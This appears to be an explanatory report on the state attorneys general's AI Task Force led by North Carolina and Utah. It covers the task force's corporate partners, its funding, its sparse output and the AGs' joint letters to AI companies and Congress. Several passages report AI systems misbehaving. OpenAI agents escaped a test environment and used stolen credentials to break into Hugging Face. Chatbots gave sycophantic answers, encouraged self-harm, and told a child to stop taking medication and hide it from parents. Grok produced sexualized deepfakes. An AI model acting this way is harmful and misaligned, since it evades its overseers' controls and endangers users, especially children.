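# The Attorneys General's AI Task Force Led by North Carolina and Utah

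## What is the AI Task Force, and who belongs to it?

The AI Task Force is a bipartisan group of American state attorneys general that works with AI companies to identify risks from artificial intelligence and draw up safeguards for developers. Its chairs, Jeff Jackson, the Democratic attorney general of North Carolina, and Derek Brown, the Republican attorney general of Utah, announced it on November 13, 2025. Its partners from the start were Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit, the Attorney General Alliance (AGA), facilitates the work. Attorneys general can investigate and sue the companies they work with through the task force, and several have since sued OpenAI.

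### What a state attorney general does

An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, who advises state agencies and the legislature and represents the public interest. The 56 AGs of the states and territories all belong to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). The US Attorney General, who heads the federal Justice Department, is not a member. Voters elect the AG in 43 states and the other seven appoint theirs, according to the Associated Press' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip* (2024). AGs' powers differ from state to state, but every AG has some role in consumer protection, which is the role AI companies mostly have to deal with.

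An AG who suspects a company of breaking the law usually investigates first, and can compel the company to hand over documents before filing a lawsuit. Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 after one of its experimental models gained unauthorized access to several computer networks in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026), John Eakins of Delaware told a data privacy panel that states ask for board minutes because they want to know what management is doing. If the evidence is strong enough, the AG can sue, usually in the state's own courts, or settle. A company that settles typically pays money, changes its conduct or both. Once a judge has entered the terms as an order, the state can go back to court to enforce them.

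Most of these cases rest on state consumer protection statutes, which lawyers call UDAP laws, for "unfair and deceptive acts and practices." These laws predate chatbots by decades and apply to nearly anything sold to the public.

To prove deception under the federal test, which many states follow, the government must show that a company's statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. An unfairness claim concerns the harm a product or practice does to people, and it can succeed even if the company never said anything false. The federal test for unfairness requires that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh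 it.

Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers although its own tests found that the bot encourages self-harm in long conversations. The advertisement supports a deception claim. Even if the company had never mentioned safety, an AG could still argue unfairness because the injury is grave, a fourteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen it, and the company could have prevented it with little burden on anyone. Some states have a general ban on deception but not on unfairness, so their AGs have fewer grounds to sue. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they relied on unfair and deceptive trade practices laws and objected above all to the company's marketing of ChatGPT as safe, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

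AGs have also made a habit of acting together since the 1990s, when the states jointly sued the tobacco industry. They later did the same in cases about opioids and faulty car airbags. Each AG still signs or sues for one state only and cannot commit another. But a company has far more to lose when it faces thirty states instead of one, and the states can share the work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of AGs was investigating OpenAI in June 2026. Eakins said that 80 to 90 percent of the meetings on Delaware's calendar were multistate.

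### The launch

Jackson and Brown launched the AI Task Force with two nearly identical press releases, the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) and one from the Utah Attorney General. The two men promised to identify new AI issues, develop basic safeguards for developers and create a standing forum for attorneys general. The North Carolina release is dated Thursday, November 13, but CNN reported that the announcement came on a Monday, which is probably a mistake.

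Jackson gave Congress's inaction as his reason: "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait." In an interview with CNN's Duffy, in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers*, he complained more bluntly that federal lawmakers had done nothing about social media or internet privacy, "not even for kids," and had nearly stopped the states from doing anything about AI either. He meant a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which he, Brown and other AGs had helped remove from a federal budget bill earlier that year. His complaint was slightly overstated, since Congress had passed one AI law in 2025, the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. But he was right that Congress had not set general rules for AI developers. It still had not done so in September 2026, when 26 AGs called for regulation of the industry in a letter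 announced in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Brown gave different reasons, speaking of privacy and of freedom from "manipulation or exploitation by powerful technologies."

OpenAI and Microsoft both supplied statements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, thanked the two AGs for "bringing everyone together for this important conversation" and said that state AGs have a key role in making sure people can trust the technology. Kia Floyd, Microsoft's general manager of state government affairs, said the company was "proud to join" and wanted to "promote innovation and consumer protection." Neither executive mentioned enforcement or committed their company to a particular safeguard.

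### Who belongs to it

Jackson and Brown lead the task force and are the only people named on the Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page. There is less evidence about who else belongs.

At the launch, Jackson and Brown expected AGs from other states to join. A profile of Jackson on the website of the Rowan County Democrats, a local party branch in North Carolina, says he addressed "dozens of attorneys general" at the group's inaugural meeting. This is thin evidence of membership, since AGs who attended did not necessarily join. No public list of members appears to exist.

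The two attorneys general's offices named only two companies as members, OpenAI and Microsoft. Jackson's office wrote under its headline that "other leaders in AI industry" had also joined, a line that Brown's office left out. Both offices referred to "leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Microsoft," which suggests there were others. The two AGs expected more companies to join. More than a year later, no third company appears to have announced that it has, so the public evidence doesn't support counting Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI or the makers of companion chatbots as members.

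The companies' role in the group is also unclear. Law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) described Brown and Jackson as leading the task force "in conjunction with" industry figures from Microsoft and OpenAI. The two AG offices called the companies partners but did not name them as chairs. Nobody has published a rule on whether a company can vote on a safeguard, veto one, or only comment.

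Jackson and Brown created the AI Task Force by announcing it, and the North Carolina Department of Justice later wrote that the two AGs had "formed" it. There is no sign of a charter. Neither office mentioned a statute, charter or budget at the launch, and there is no mention of any on the AGA's page for the group. On that basis, the AI Task Force has no subpoena power and cannot fine anyone, and its safeguards are voluntary. Any force it has comes from the powers that each participating AG already held.

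### The Attorney General Alliance and its money

The AGA began as the Conference of Western Attorneys General, a group of 15 western states and three territories that dealt with matters such as public lands, minerals and Native American law. By 2019 the conference's network included more than 40 states and territories, according to the Attorney General Alliance's *Our Mission* page, and it set up the AGA to handle national topics such as cannabis, sports betting and cybercrime. The AGA had 51 member states and territories by January 2025, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *AG Taylor New Chair of Attorney General Alliance* (2025).

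The Attorney General Alliance (AGA) is easy to confuse with the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which is about a century old and has much the same AGs as members. NAAG is the more formal body. It endorses a bill only if at least 36 AGs from both parties approve, and it sends many of the AGs' joint letters. In one from August 2025, 44 AGs, with Jackson among the leaders, warned AI companies including OpenAI and Microsoft about children and chatbots (the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025)). The AGA is mainly a place for AGs to meet, and companies attend too.

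The two bodies are also funded differently. NAAG is funded by member fees, conference registrations and investment proceeds from old court settlements, and takes no donations or sponsorships from corporations or lobbyists. The AGA depends on such donations and sponsorships. Treg Taylor of Alaska, who chaired the AGA in 2025, acknowledged in KTOO's *Alaska’s attorney general flew to South Africa and France* (2025) that dues make up a "very, very low percentage" of its budget. Alaska paid about $10,000 a year. If all 51 members paid the same, dues would bring in roughly half a million dollars a year, compared with the roughly $10 million the AGA took in between July 2022 and June 2023. CNN counted nearly $27 million in sponsorships from 2019 to 2023.

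The Attorney General Alliance's 2023 sponsorship brochure offered companies three places at events for $20,000 a year, or thirty for $150,000. Companies had to be sponsors to take part and could not buy tickets to individual events. Sponsors could also suggest working groups and white papers, and those at the higher levels could propose speakers. The list of more than 200 sponsors includes Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but not OpenAI. No later list appears to be public, so it is unknown whether OpenAI has since become a sponsor. It is also unknown whether any sponsor's money pays for the AI Task Force.

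Critics have objected to this model for years. CBS News Colorado's *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser attends lavish event in Hawaii* described AGs at events funded in part by companies they were suing. Christopher Toth, a former executive director of NAAG, told the Associated Press that lobbyists "essentially fund" the AGA's foreign trips. But NAAG is the AGA's rival, and it cosponsored the 2024 trip to France that prompted his remark. The better criticism probably comes from Tom Jones of the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative watchdog, who told KTOO that people who want tougher scrutiny of corporations cannot afford tens of thousands of dollars a year for time with the AGs, so the AGs hear only one side.

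Taylor answered that sponsorship "doesn't stop us from doing our jobs," and some evidence supports him. Amazon and Pfizer each gave the AGA at least $500,000 in 2021, and AGs later sued both. Colin Provost, who studies state AGs at University College London, told the Associated Press that sponsorship often looks bad but that a corrupting influence is harder to prove. Microsoft, one of the AI Task Force's two known corporate partners, had already been paying for access to AGs through the AGA, which facilitates the group. There is no public evidence that these payments bought Microsoft its place, and OpenAI, the other partner, got one without appearing on the 2023 list.

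AI companies also give money to the Democratic and Republican Attorneys General Associations, partisan campaign committees that are separate from the AGA. In *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, Moore (2026) found from the committees' disclosures that OpenAI had given the Democratic association $200,000 and the Republican one $75,000 since the start of 2025. Microsoft gave the Democratic association $52,500, about as much as in earlier years. Google, Meta and Amazon gave to both, although none has publicly joined the AI Task Force.

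### Similar names and a misdated article

Several other bodies have almost the same name. Washington State's legislature created an AI Task Force by statute in 2024, and the state Attorney General's Office administered it. Its 19 members, including a Microsoft policy director, are publicly listed. It published minutes of many of its meetings and, in July 2026, a final report. Crowell & Moring confused this task force with the national one. In its alert on the Jackson and Brown group, the firm told companies that wanted to comment or attend to write to an atg.wa.gov address, which belongs to Washington State, and pointed the public to Washington's subcommittee meetings. No one has announced any open meetings of the national group.

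The US Justice Department has two task forces of its own. It announced the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, on the president's orders, mainly to challenge state laws that regulate AI (Baker Botts, *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*). Its lawyers may therefore face AGs from the national group in court. In November 2026, the department added a second task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

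A misdated article can also make the task force look half a year younger than it is. PYMNTS's *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2025) came out on November 21 and correctly placed the launch in the previous week. PYMNTS also has nearly the same text online dated April 30, 2026, still with the words "last week", but there was no second launch that spring.

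## What did it set out to do, and what has it produced?

By December 2026, the AI Task Force had held one publicly known meeting, and web searches found no draft or final safeguards from the task force. Jackson and Brown had promised more, but set no deadline.

### The three aims

The North Carolina Department of Justice's launch release added detail to the three aims. The task force would work with law enforcement and experts to identify emerging issues, its safeguards would especially protect children, and AGs would use the standing forum to coordinate their responses.

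Identifying issues is the easiest of these goals to claim, since any discussion of deepfakes would count. It is fairer to judge the task force by whether it gave attorneys general something they could use, such as an early warning about a new scam or training for their investigators.

Safeguards would have to be in writing, adopted by at least one developer, and specific enough for an outsider to check whether a company follows them. "Do not let the chatbot hold sexual conversations with anyone under 18" would be specific enough, but "protect children from harm" would not.

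A standing forum has to keep meeting, and it should also lead AGs to take joint action they would not have taken otherwise. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has done so, because AGs don't usually explain how a joint investigation began.

### The January 2026 meeting

The task force held its first meeting on January 14, 2026. The law firm Orrick (2026) gives the fullest account, and Kingdollar's *As Jeff Jackson battles Trump* (2026), an NC Newsline profile reposted by the Rowan County Democrats, adds further detail. The "dozens of attorneys general" who attended apparently met online, since the profile's picture of the meeting, from a livestream by Jackson's department, shows a group of faces on a screen. Neither account lists the states or mentions anyone from OpenAI or Microsoft, so it is unclear whether the companies took part.

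Jackson called AI "the issue of our time." He cited medical advances as an example of its benefits and deepfakes and robocalls as examples of its risks, and he wanted the group to work on consumer protection, business innovation and public safety. He also asked the AGs to stay united across party lines, saying, "We are stronger when we speak with one voice." Brown, one of the chairs, agreed that AI offers high rewards at high risk, but he talked more about enforcement. He said AGs can often act faster than legislatures and may sometimes need to sue. Two AI companies had joined the group as partners by the time he said this, at its first meeting.

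Tania Maestas, the AGA's deputy executive and general counsel, led a discussion among the states. The states were worried about child safety, deepfake pornography, privacy, security and confidentiality. They also thought AI could improve work and create business opportunities if companies deployed it responsibly.

Afterwards Jackson and Brown took questions from the press. Both said their priorities included deepfake pornography, chatbots' effect on children, and holding large technology companies accountable for harmful content. They were also seriously concerned about how deepfakes of political candidates could affect elections. They added that AGs' own offices were using AI more and still developing policies for it.

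Fraud was also on the agenda. Jackson told Kingdollar he hoped to focus on voice cloning, deepfakes and AI robocalls. Voice cloning software lets a scammer phone a grandmother in what sounds like her grandson's voice. Jackson's office had already won a court order fining an AI voice provider $5 million for enabling robocalls. Fraud may be the easiest subject for the task force to agree on, since neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has much to gain from scam calls.

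The press also asked about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In December 2025, a month after the launch, President Trump had issued an order against "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, threatening to withhold money from states that did not comply. The task force said it would continue regardless. Brown argued that states are "laboratories of democracy" and can move faster than Washington. Jackson thought losing the states' rules without a replacement from Congress would be worse than having rules that vary by state.

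### What has come out since

According to Orrick, the task force planned to hold more meetings to track new issues and coordinate the states' responses. There appears to be no public announcement of a second meeting. The Attorney General Alliance (AGA) had an event scheduled in Santa Fe for late February 2026, but there is no sign that the task force met there. In May 2026 the AGA's page for the group still listed only its chairs, a description and its three aims. The Utah Attorney General's *2025 Impact* mentions only the group's formation, though a review of 2025 would have had little else to report.

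The only things the task force has clearly delivered are one well-attended meeting and a set of shared concerns. This is some progress on identifying issues, but not much. Jackson and Brown already knew about deepfake pornography before the meeting, since earlier in 2025 they had both pressed search engines, banks and payment platforms to stop people from profiting from it.

The standing forum may be under way. In late September 2026, *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations* (Eastwood 2026), a story from the North Carolina radio station WHKY, still described Jackson as co-leading the task force, so it had apparently not disbanded. But the story was about the letter in which 26 AGs asked Congress to regulate the industry, and it mentioned the task force only as part of Jackson's record. A November 2025 press release from Jackson's office, which NC Political News reposted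 as *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, mentioned it in much the same way while reporting AGs' opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws. Neither the letter nor the opposition to the ban appears to have been the task force's own work. So far, such work is harder to find than mentions of the task force in accounts of Jackson's record.

There is no public record of the task force issuing safeguards, sending out drafts for comment, or obtaining a commitment from any company. These may still exist, since attorneys general and companies could be exchanging drafts in private, where companies might be franker. But parents cannot rely on safeguards they have never seen, and the public cannot hold a company to a commitment it has not made public.

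Washington State's separate AI Task Force shows how much a group like this can publish. Its eight subcommittees held more than 75 meetings, many open to the public, according to the Washington State Attorney General. At its last public meeting, on April 24, 2026, it voted to recommend a permanent advisory body on AI and the regulation of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The comparison is a little unfair, because that task force was backed by a statute, while the national group depends on busy officials from many states choosing to take part. Still, the national group could have published an agenda or a draft without a statute.

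### How a voluntary safeguard could become binding

Any guardrails the task force develops will "technically be voluntary," as CNN's Duffy put it. A developer could ignore a safeguard, or adopt and later drop it, and no AG could sue over that alone. But a safeguard can still gain legal force, because AGs, courts and legislatures have powers the task force lacks.

If the task force published a safeguard saying that developers should keep their chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, OpenAI and Microsoft could probably both accept it, even though they disagree about adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said the company would let verified adults have erotic conversations with its chatbot. Shortly afterwards Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told CNN that Microsoft would not allow sexual or romantic conversations even for adults. He wanted to make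 "an AI you trust your kids to use."

The safeguard could first become enforceable when a company publicly adopts it and then fails to follow it. Suppose a company announces on its website that its chatbot never has sexual conversations with users under 18, but parents complain to an AG that it does. The AG's staff open test accounts as 14-year-olds, confirm the complaints, and demand company records that show how often this happens and who knew. The AG can then sue for deception. In a guide for regulators, the privacy group EPIC recommends using consumer protection law this way against false claims about chatbot safety, without waiting for new chatbot laws.

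In such a case, the court would enforce what the company said, not the safeguard itself. This gives companies a reason to promise little, or to make vague statements that are hard to prove false, such as that they "take safety seriously."

In states that also ban unfair practices, a company would be less protected by staying silent. An AG could point out that competitors had adopted the safeguard at little cost, which would make it harder to argue that the benefits of omitting it outweighed the harm to children. New York recently gave its AG this option by adding "unfair" and "abusive" practices to a law that had covered only deceptive ones. Orrick explains that, under the new law, it can be abusive to take unreasonable advantage of someone who cannot protect their own interests when choosing or using a product, a description that seems to fit a fourteen-year-old using a chatbot.

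A settlement is firmer because its terms could include the safeguard word for word, and once a judge had entered them as an order, the AG would only have to show that the company had violated it. Brown's office has used this method against a different kind of company. In September 2025, Utah and the Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed order with Aylo, which runs some of the world's largest pornography sites. It required Aylo to set up a program to remove child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual material and pay $5 million, according to the Utah Attorney General. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, so competitors can carry on as before.

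Legislatures have got well ahead of the AI Task Force on chatbots and children. A statute binds every company it covers, whether or not the company has promised anything. California passed SB 243 in 2025, before the task force existed. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to prevent the chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains. By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws of some kind, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026).

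The details of a law can decide whether it protects a particular child. Transformer's March 2026 article *Six states, one playbook* compared how several bills handled this. In Arizona's, some of the rules for children applied only to "an account holder who is a minor," so they would not have covered a 14-year-old using a chatbot without an account. Hawaii's bill covered cases where the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that this could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about their users. To write a good safeguard that legislatures could copy, the task force would also have to settle how hard a company must try to find out which users are children.

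New York's RAISE Act also combines companies' promises with a statute. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to write and publish their own safety frameworks, so they can no longer avoid legal risk by promising nothing. The state's AG can sue a developer that makes false statements or fails to file required reports, with penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

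### Are the companies writing their own rules?

One objection to the AI Task Force is that OpenAI and Microsoft are helping to write their own rules. If they weaken a safeguard, a legislature could copy the weakened version into law.

Something like this has already happened with state chatbot bills, though through lobbying rather than the task force. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (September 2026) found that the tech industry had heavy input into many of these bills. Some became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the most popular chatbots. Transformer had reported the same pattern in March in similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could have exempted Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a Google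 representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen any model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see."

Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance and wanted a different bill in Hawaii, worried that weak laws would let legislators feel "they fixed the problem" while children remained unprotected. Weak safeguards from the AI Task Force could do similar harm. A company could cite them as the standard that AGs from both parties had endorsed and ask legislators to go no further, even though the safeguards could not exempt it from any legal duty.

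The bills also give companies a reason to want good relations with AGs. The most restrictive bills let only the AG enforce them, so families could not sue under them. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that this is a problem in states where the AG lacks the staff to enforce the law. Under such a law, a company's main legal worry is what the state's AG decides to do, and companies can get to know many AGs through the task force.

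AGs still have good reason to include the companies, because developers know things that AGs need to know, such as how reliably a chatbot can guess a user's age and which safeguards can actually be built. Washington State's task force included Microsoft too, but it also sent its draft recommendations to more than 300 stakeholders for comment and then voted on them in public, so people could see what the members were proposing and object to it. Google at least made its suggestions in Hawaii at a legislative hearing. The public has no way to know what OpenAI or Microsoft has proposed to the national group, if anything.

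Jackson told Duffy that the task force differs from "a group of think tanks coming together" to write safety principles because it brings together people who can sue. AGs who track AI risks together may find it easier to take joint legal action when a company harms consumers. Brown also said in January that AGs may need to sue.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the group has no power, but a weaker one to the worry about who writes the safeguards. The threat of a lawsuit may push companies to accept stricter terms than they would choose, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has without a published draft. Attorneys general could also act together before the task force existed, as 44 of them did in their August 2025 letter to AI companies. No public evidence shows that any joint investigation or lawsuit since then began in the task force.

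## How does it fit with the attorneys general's joint letters?

The joint letters are easier to trace than the task force's work because they are public and list their signers. The table covers nine letters from May 2025 to November 2026, three to AI companies and six to Congress. Jackson signed six and Brown signed eight. They led two together, but there is no evidence that the task force wrote or organized any of the nine.

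| Date | Sent to | Subject | Signers | Jackson | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Congress | Against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 40 | Signed | Signed |
| August 25, 2025 | 13 companies | Children and chatbots | 44 | Co-led | Signed |
| November 25, 2025 | Congress | Against a ban on state AI laws | 36 | Co-led | Co-led |
| December 9, 2025 | 13 companies | "Sycophantic and delusional" outputs | 42 | No | Signed |
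| January 23, 2026 | xAI | Grok's nonconsensual sexual images | 35 | Co-led | Co-led |
| February 10, 2026 | Congress | For the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act | 40 | No | Signed |
| May 26, 2026 | Congress | Against the House's KIDS Act | 44 | Signed | Signed |
| September 2026 | Congress | For federal regulation of AI | 26 | Signed | No |
| November 4, 2026 | Congress | For the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act | 45 | No | Signed |

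### The August 2025 letter on children and chatbots

Two Democrats, Jackson and Kwame Raoul of Illinois, led the August letter with two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina. The copy from NAAG (2025) lists 13 recipients. Seven were large technology companies or AI developers (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, Anthropic and xAI), one was the search company Perplexity AI, and five were companion chatbot businesses (Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Chai AI and Nomi AI). 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* wrongly counted only 11 and left out Microsoft.

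Internal Meta documents uncovered by Reuters had angered the AGs most. The documents approved chatbots that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children." The AGs also cited a lawsuit alleging that a sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, and another alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had hinted that a teenager should kill his parents.

Yet the AGs set no deadline and listed no specific changes. Their closest thing to a rule was "Don't hurt kids," and no outsider could check whether a company was following it. The letter was more useful as a warning. "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it," the AGs wrote, and a company that had received the letter would have trouble arguing later that it hadn't known of the danger.

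Replika told 404 Media that it shared the AGs' commitment and that its chatbot was only for adults. Meta declined to comment, but it had recently introduced controls to stop its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance, according to the trade site SHOOTonline. OpenAI said it would add parental controls, including alerts to parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. The letter may have had little to do with either change, since Meta and OpenAI were also facing bad press over chatbots and teenagers.

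### The December 2025 letter and its 16 demands

Less than four weeks after OpenAI and Microsoft became the task force's partners, 42 AGs sent a much more demanding letter to the same 13 companies, including those two. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, JB McCuskey of West Virginia and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts led it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The AGs wanted meetings with the companies and a commitment by January 16, 2026 to make the changes.

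A chatbot is sycophantic when it seeks the user's approval at the expense of the truth. The AGs partly blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them. The AGs used "delusional" to describe outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot poses as a human. One chatbot told a user, "you're not hallucinating this."

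The AGs linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. They also described a bot that told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the child's parents.

The copy from the Iowa Attorney General (2025) sets out 16 demands. The AGs wanted developers to test each model for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before releasing it, and to publish the results. Developers should also let academics and civil society groups run their own tests and publish without the company's permission. Outside auditors should examine the models. Regulators should be able to review the audits and should receive regular assessments of the risks to children. The AGs also wanted written policies against sycophancy and manipulative design, training for the people who rate answers, and public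 reports on training data and on where a model might be biased or misleading.

Once a chatbot is in use, its screen should always show a warning about harmful outputs. The company should log incidents publicly, respond quickly (the AGs suggested 24 hours for the riskiest outputs), publish statistics on complaints and notify users who were exposed. If it can't stop the dangerous outputs, it should recall the product, which for a chatbot presumably means taking it offline.

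The attorneys general also make demands about how the companies are run. They want named executives to be accountable for safety, staff evaluations to take safety results into account, safety decisions to be separate from efforts to raise revenue, and employees who report problems to be protected.

For children, the AGs wanted chatbots to adjust their conversations to the user's age and never to encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. They also wanted each company to publish a protocol on whether and when it will alert parents, mental health professionals or the police.

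The AGs warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law. They cited consumer protection law, the duty to warn users of risks, and the duty not to market defective products. They also noted that giving mental health advice without a license is illegal.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and that it shared the AGs' concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment (Friedman, 2025, *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*). No formal answer from any company appears to be public, so it is unclear whether any accepted the demands.

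The December list is the closest thing to a public statement of what AGs want from AI developers. Its demands for recalls and independent audits go well beyond the "basic safeguards" that Jackson and Brown promised. But the list is narrower than the task force's remit, with nothing on voice cloning scams or election deepfakes. Some of the demands, such as the permanent warning, would be easy to check, while others, such as "reasonable and appropriate safety tests," are vague.

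If the task force ever publishes safeguards, people can compare them with this list. If outside audits were missing, for example, it would be fair to ask whether OpenAI and Microsoft had objected to them. The omission would not prove that they had, because Jackson never signed the December letter and may not have wanted everything in it.

### The January 2026 letter to xAI

Jackson and Brown helped lead the letter to xAI, along with Sunday and William Tong of Connecticut, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. xAI owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X, where users had been asking Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. Grok generated and posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 41 percent were sexualized images of women, according to New York Times figures quoted in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney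 General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Demanding xAI Stop Creating* (2026).

xAI had already taken some steps, and the number of such images seemed to have fallen. The 35 AGs wanted to know how the company would make Grok incapable of producing them, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. They accepted that other AI platforms had similar problems but thought Grok "merits special attention," as the lawyers Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, noted. The AGs' announcements gave no deadline.

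Of the nine letters, this one is the most likely to be connected to the task force. Both chairs led it, and nine days earlier, at the task force's first meeting, they had named deepfake pornography as a priority. But Jackson's office mentioned the task force only as background. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI Demanding Change* (2026) instead traces the letter to a meeting about Grok between xAI and a group of AGs including Sunday, who co-wrote the letter afterwards. Sunday welcomed the company's willingness to meet, but xAI doesn't appear to have published a reply to the letter.

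### The letters to Congress and the fight over preemption

AGs can threaten companies with state law only as long as Congress leaves that law in place. In May 2025, President Trump's tax bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Forty AGs objected in a joint letter, led by those of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, according to the Tennessee Attorney General. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reported that they called the moratorium "irresponsible" while Congress itself was failing to act. Brown was one of several Republicans who signed the letter, even though the moratorium was in their own party's bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

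By November, some House Republicans were considering adding a similar ban to a military funding bill. Jackson and Brown joined Letitia James, a New York Democrat, and John Formella, a New Hampshire Republican, in leading 36 AGs against it, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). The letter went out twelve days after Jackson and Brown launched the task force. According to NAAG's summary, the AGs argued that states had already passed laws against explicit deepfakes, deceiving voters, spam calls and using algorithms to set rents. A ban could have stopped states from enforcing such laws before Congress had replaced them. The AGs offered to work with Congress on federal rules.

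The ban did not make it into the military bill, so Trump turned to an executive order. "There must be only One Rulebook," he wrote on December 8, two days before the AGs released their letter on sycophantic chatbots. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," but that Congress could. A president cannot cancel a state law just by signing an order, so Trump's order relied on federal lawsuits against the states and threats to withhold money from them.

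Preemption came up again in 2026, in a dispute over two bills to protect children online. The AGs favored the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would set minimum standards for social media and gaming platforms and let states go further. It would also legally require the platforms to take reasonable steps against harm to young users, known as a duty of care. In February, forty AGs urged Congress to pass it (NAAG, *40 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Congress*, 2026).

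On May 26, 44 attorneys general opposed the House's Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. They objected that it would override state laws in many areas, contained no comprehensive duty of care, and did too little about emerging technologies, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act*. By mid-July the House had passed an online child safety package, according to Miller (2026) in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*.

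In November, 45 AGs again urged Congress to pass the Senate bill. The states had just reached a $17 billion settlement with Meta that limited how minors use Facebook and Instagram. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress to Pass Kids Online* (2026), the AGs said the settlement bound only Meta and would eventually expire, whereas a law would cover every platform. The same argument applies to chatbot companies, though the bill is mainly about social media and games.

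Twenty-six AGs signed the September 2026 letter after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, and after Anthropic and Meta admitted to incidents of their own. The AGs blamed training that rewards AI agents for reaching a goal, which can lead the agents to take reckless shortcuts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the AGs wanted from Congress. They wanted experts to oversee safety testing under federal authority, and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. They also wanted countries to cooperate on pacing AI development and preventing harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They asked Congress not to preempt state laws and to let state officials enforce the federal ones.

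### Where Jackson and Brown part

The two chairs agree about preemption. Both signed the letters against the 2025 moratorium, the ban proposed that November and the KIDS Act. They differed on whether to sign four other letters, and neither man appears to have explained why.

Jackson's absence from the December letter looks awkward because it was the first joint letter to OpenAI and Microsoft after he made them partners. He may have wanted to avoid confronting them, but Brown had the same partners and signed. Jackson also signed the September 2026 letter, which criticized OpenAI by name and suggested that its agents' actions would probably have been crimes if committed by a person. This makes it less likely that he was shielding OpenAI.

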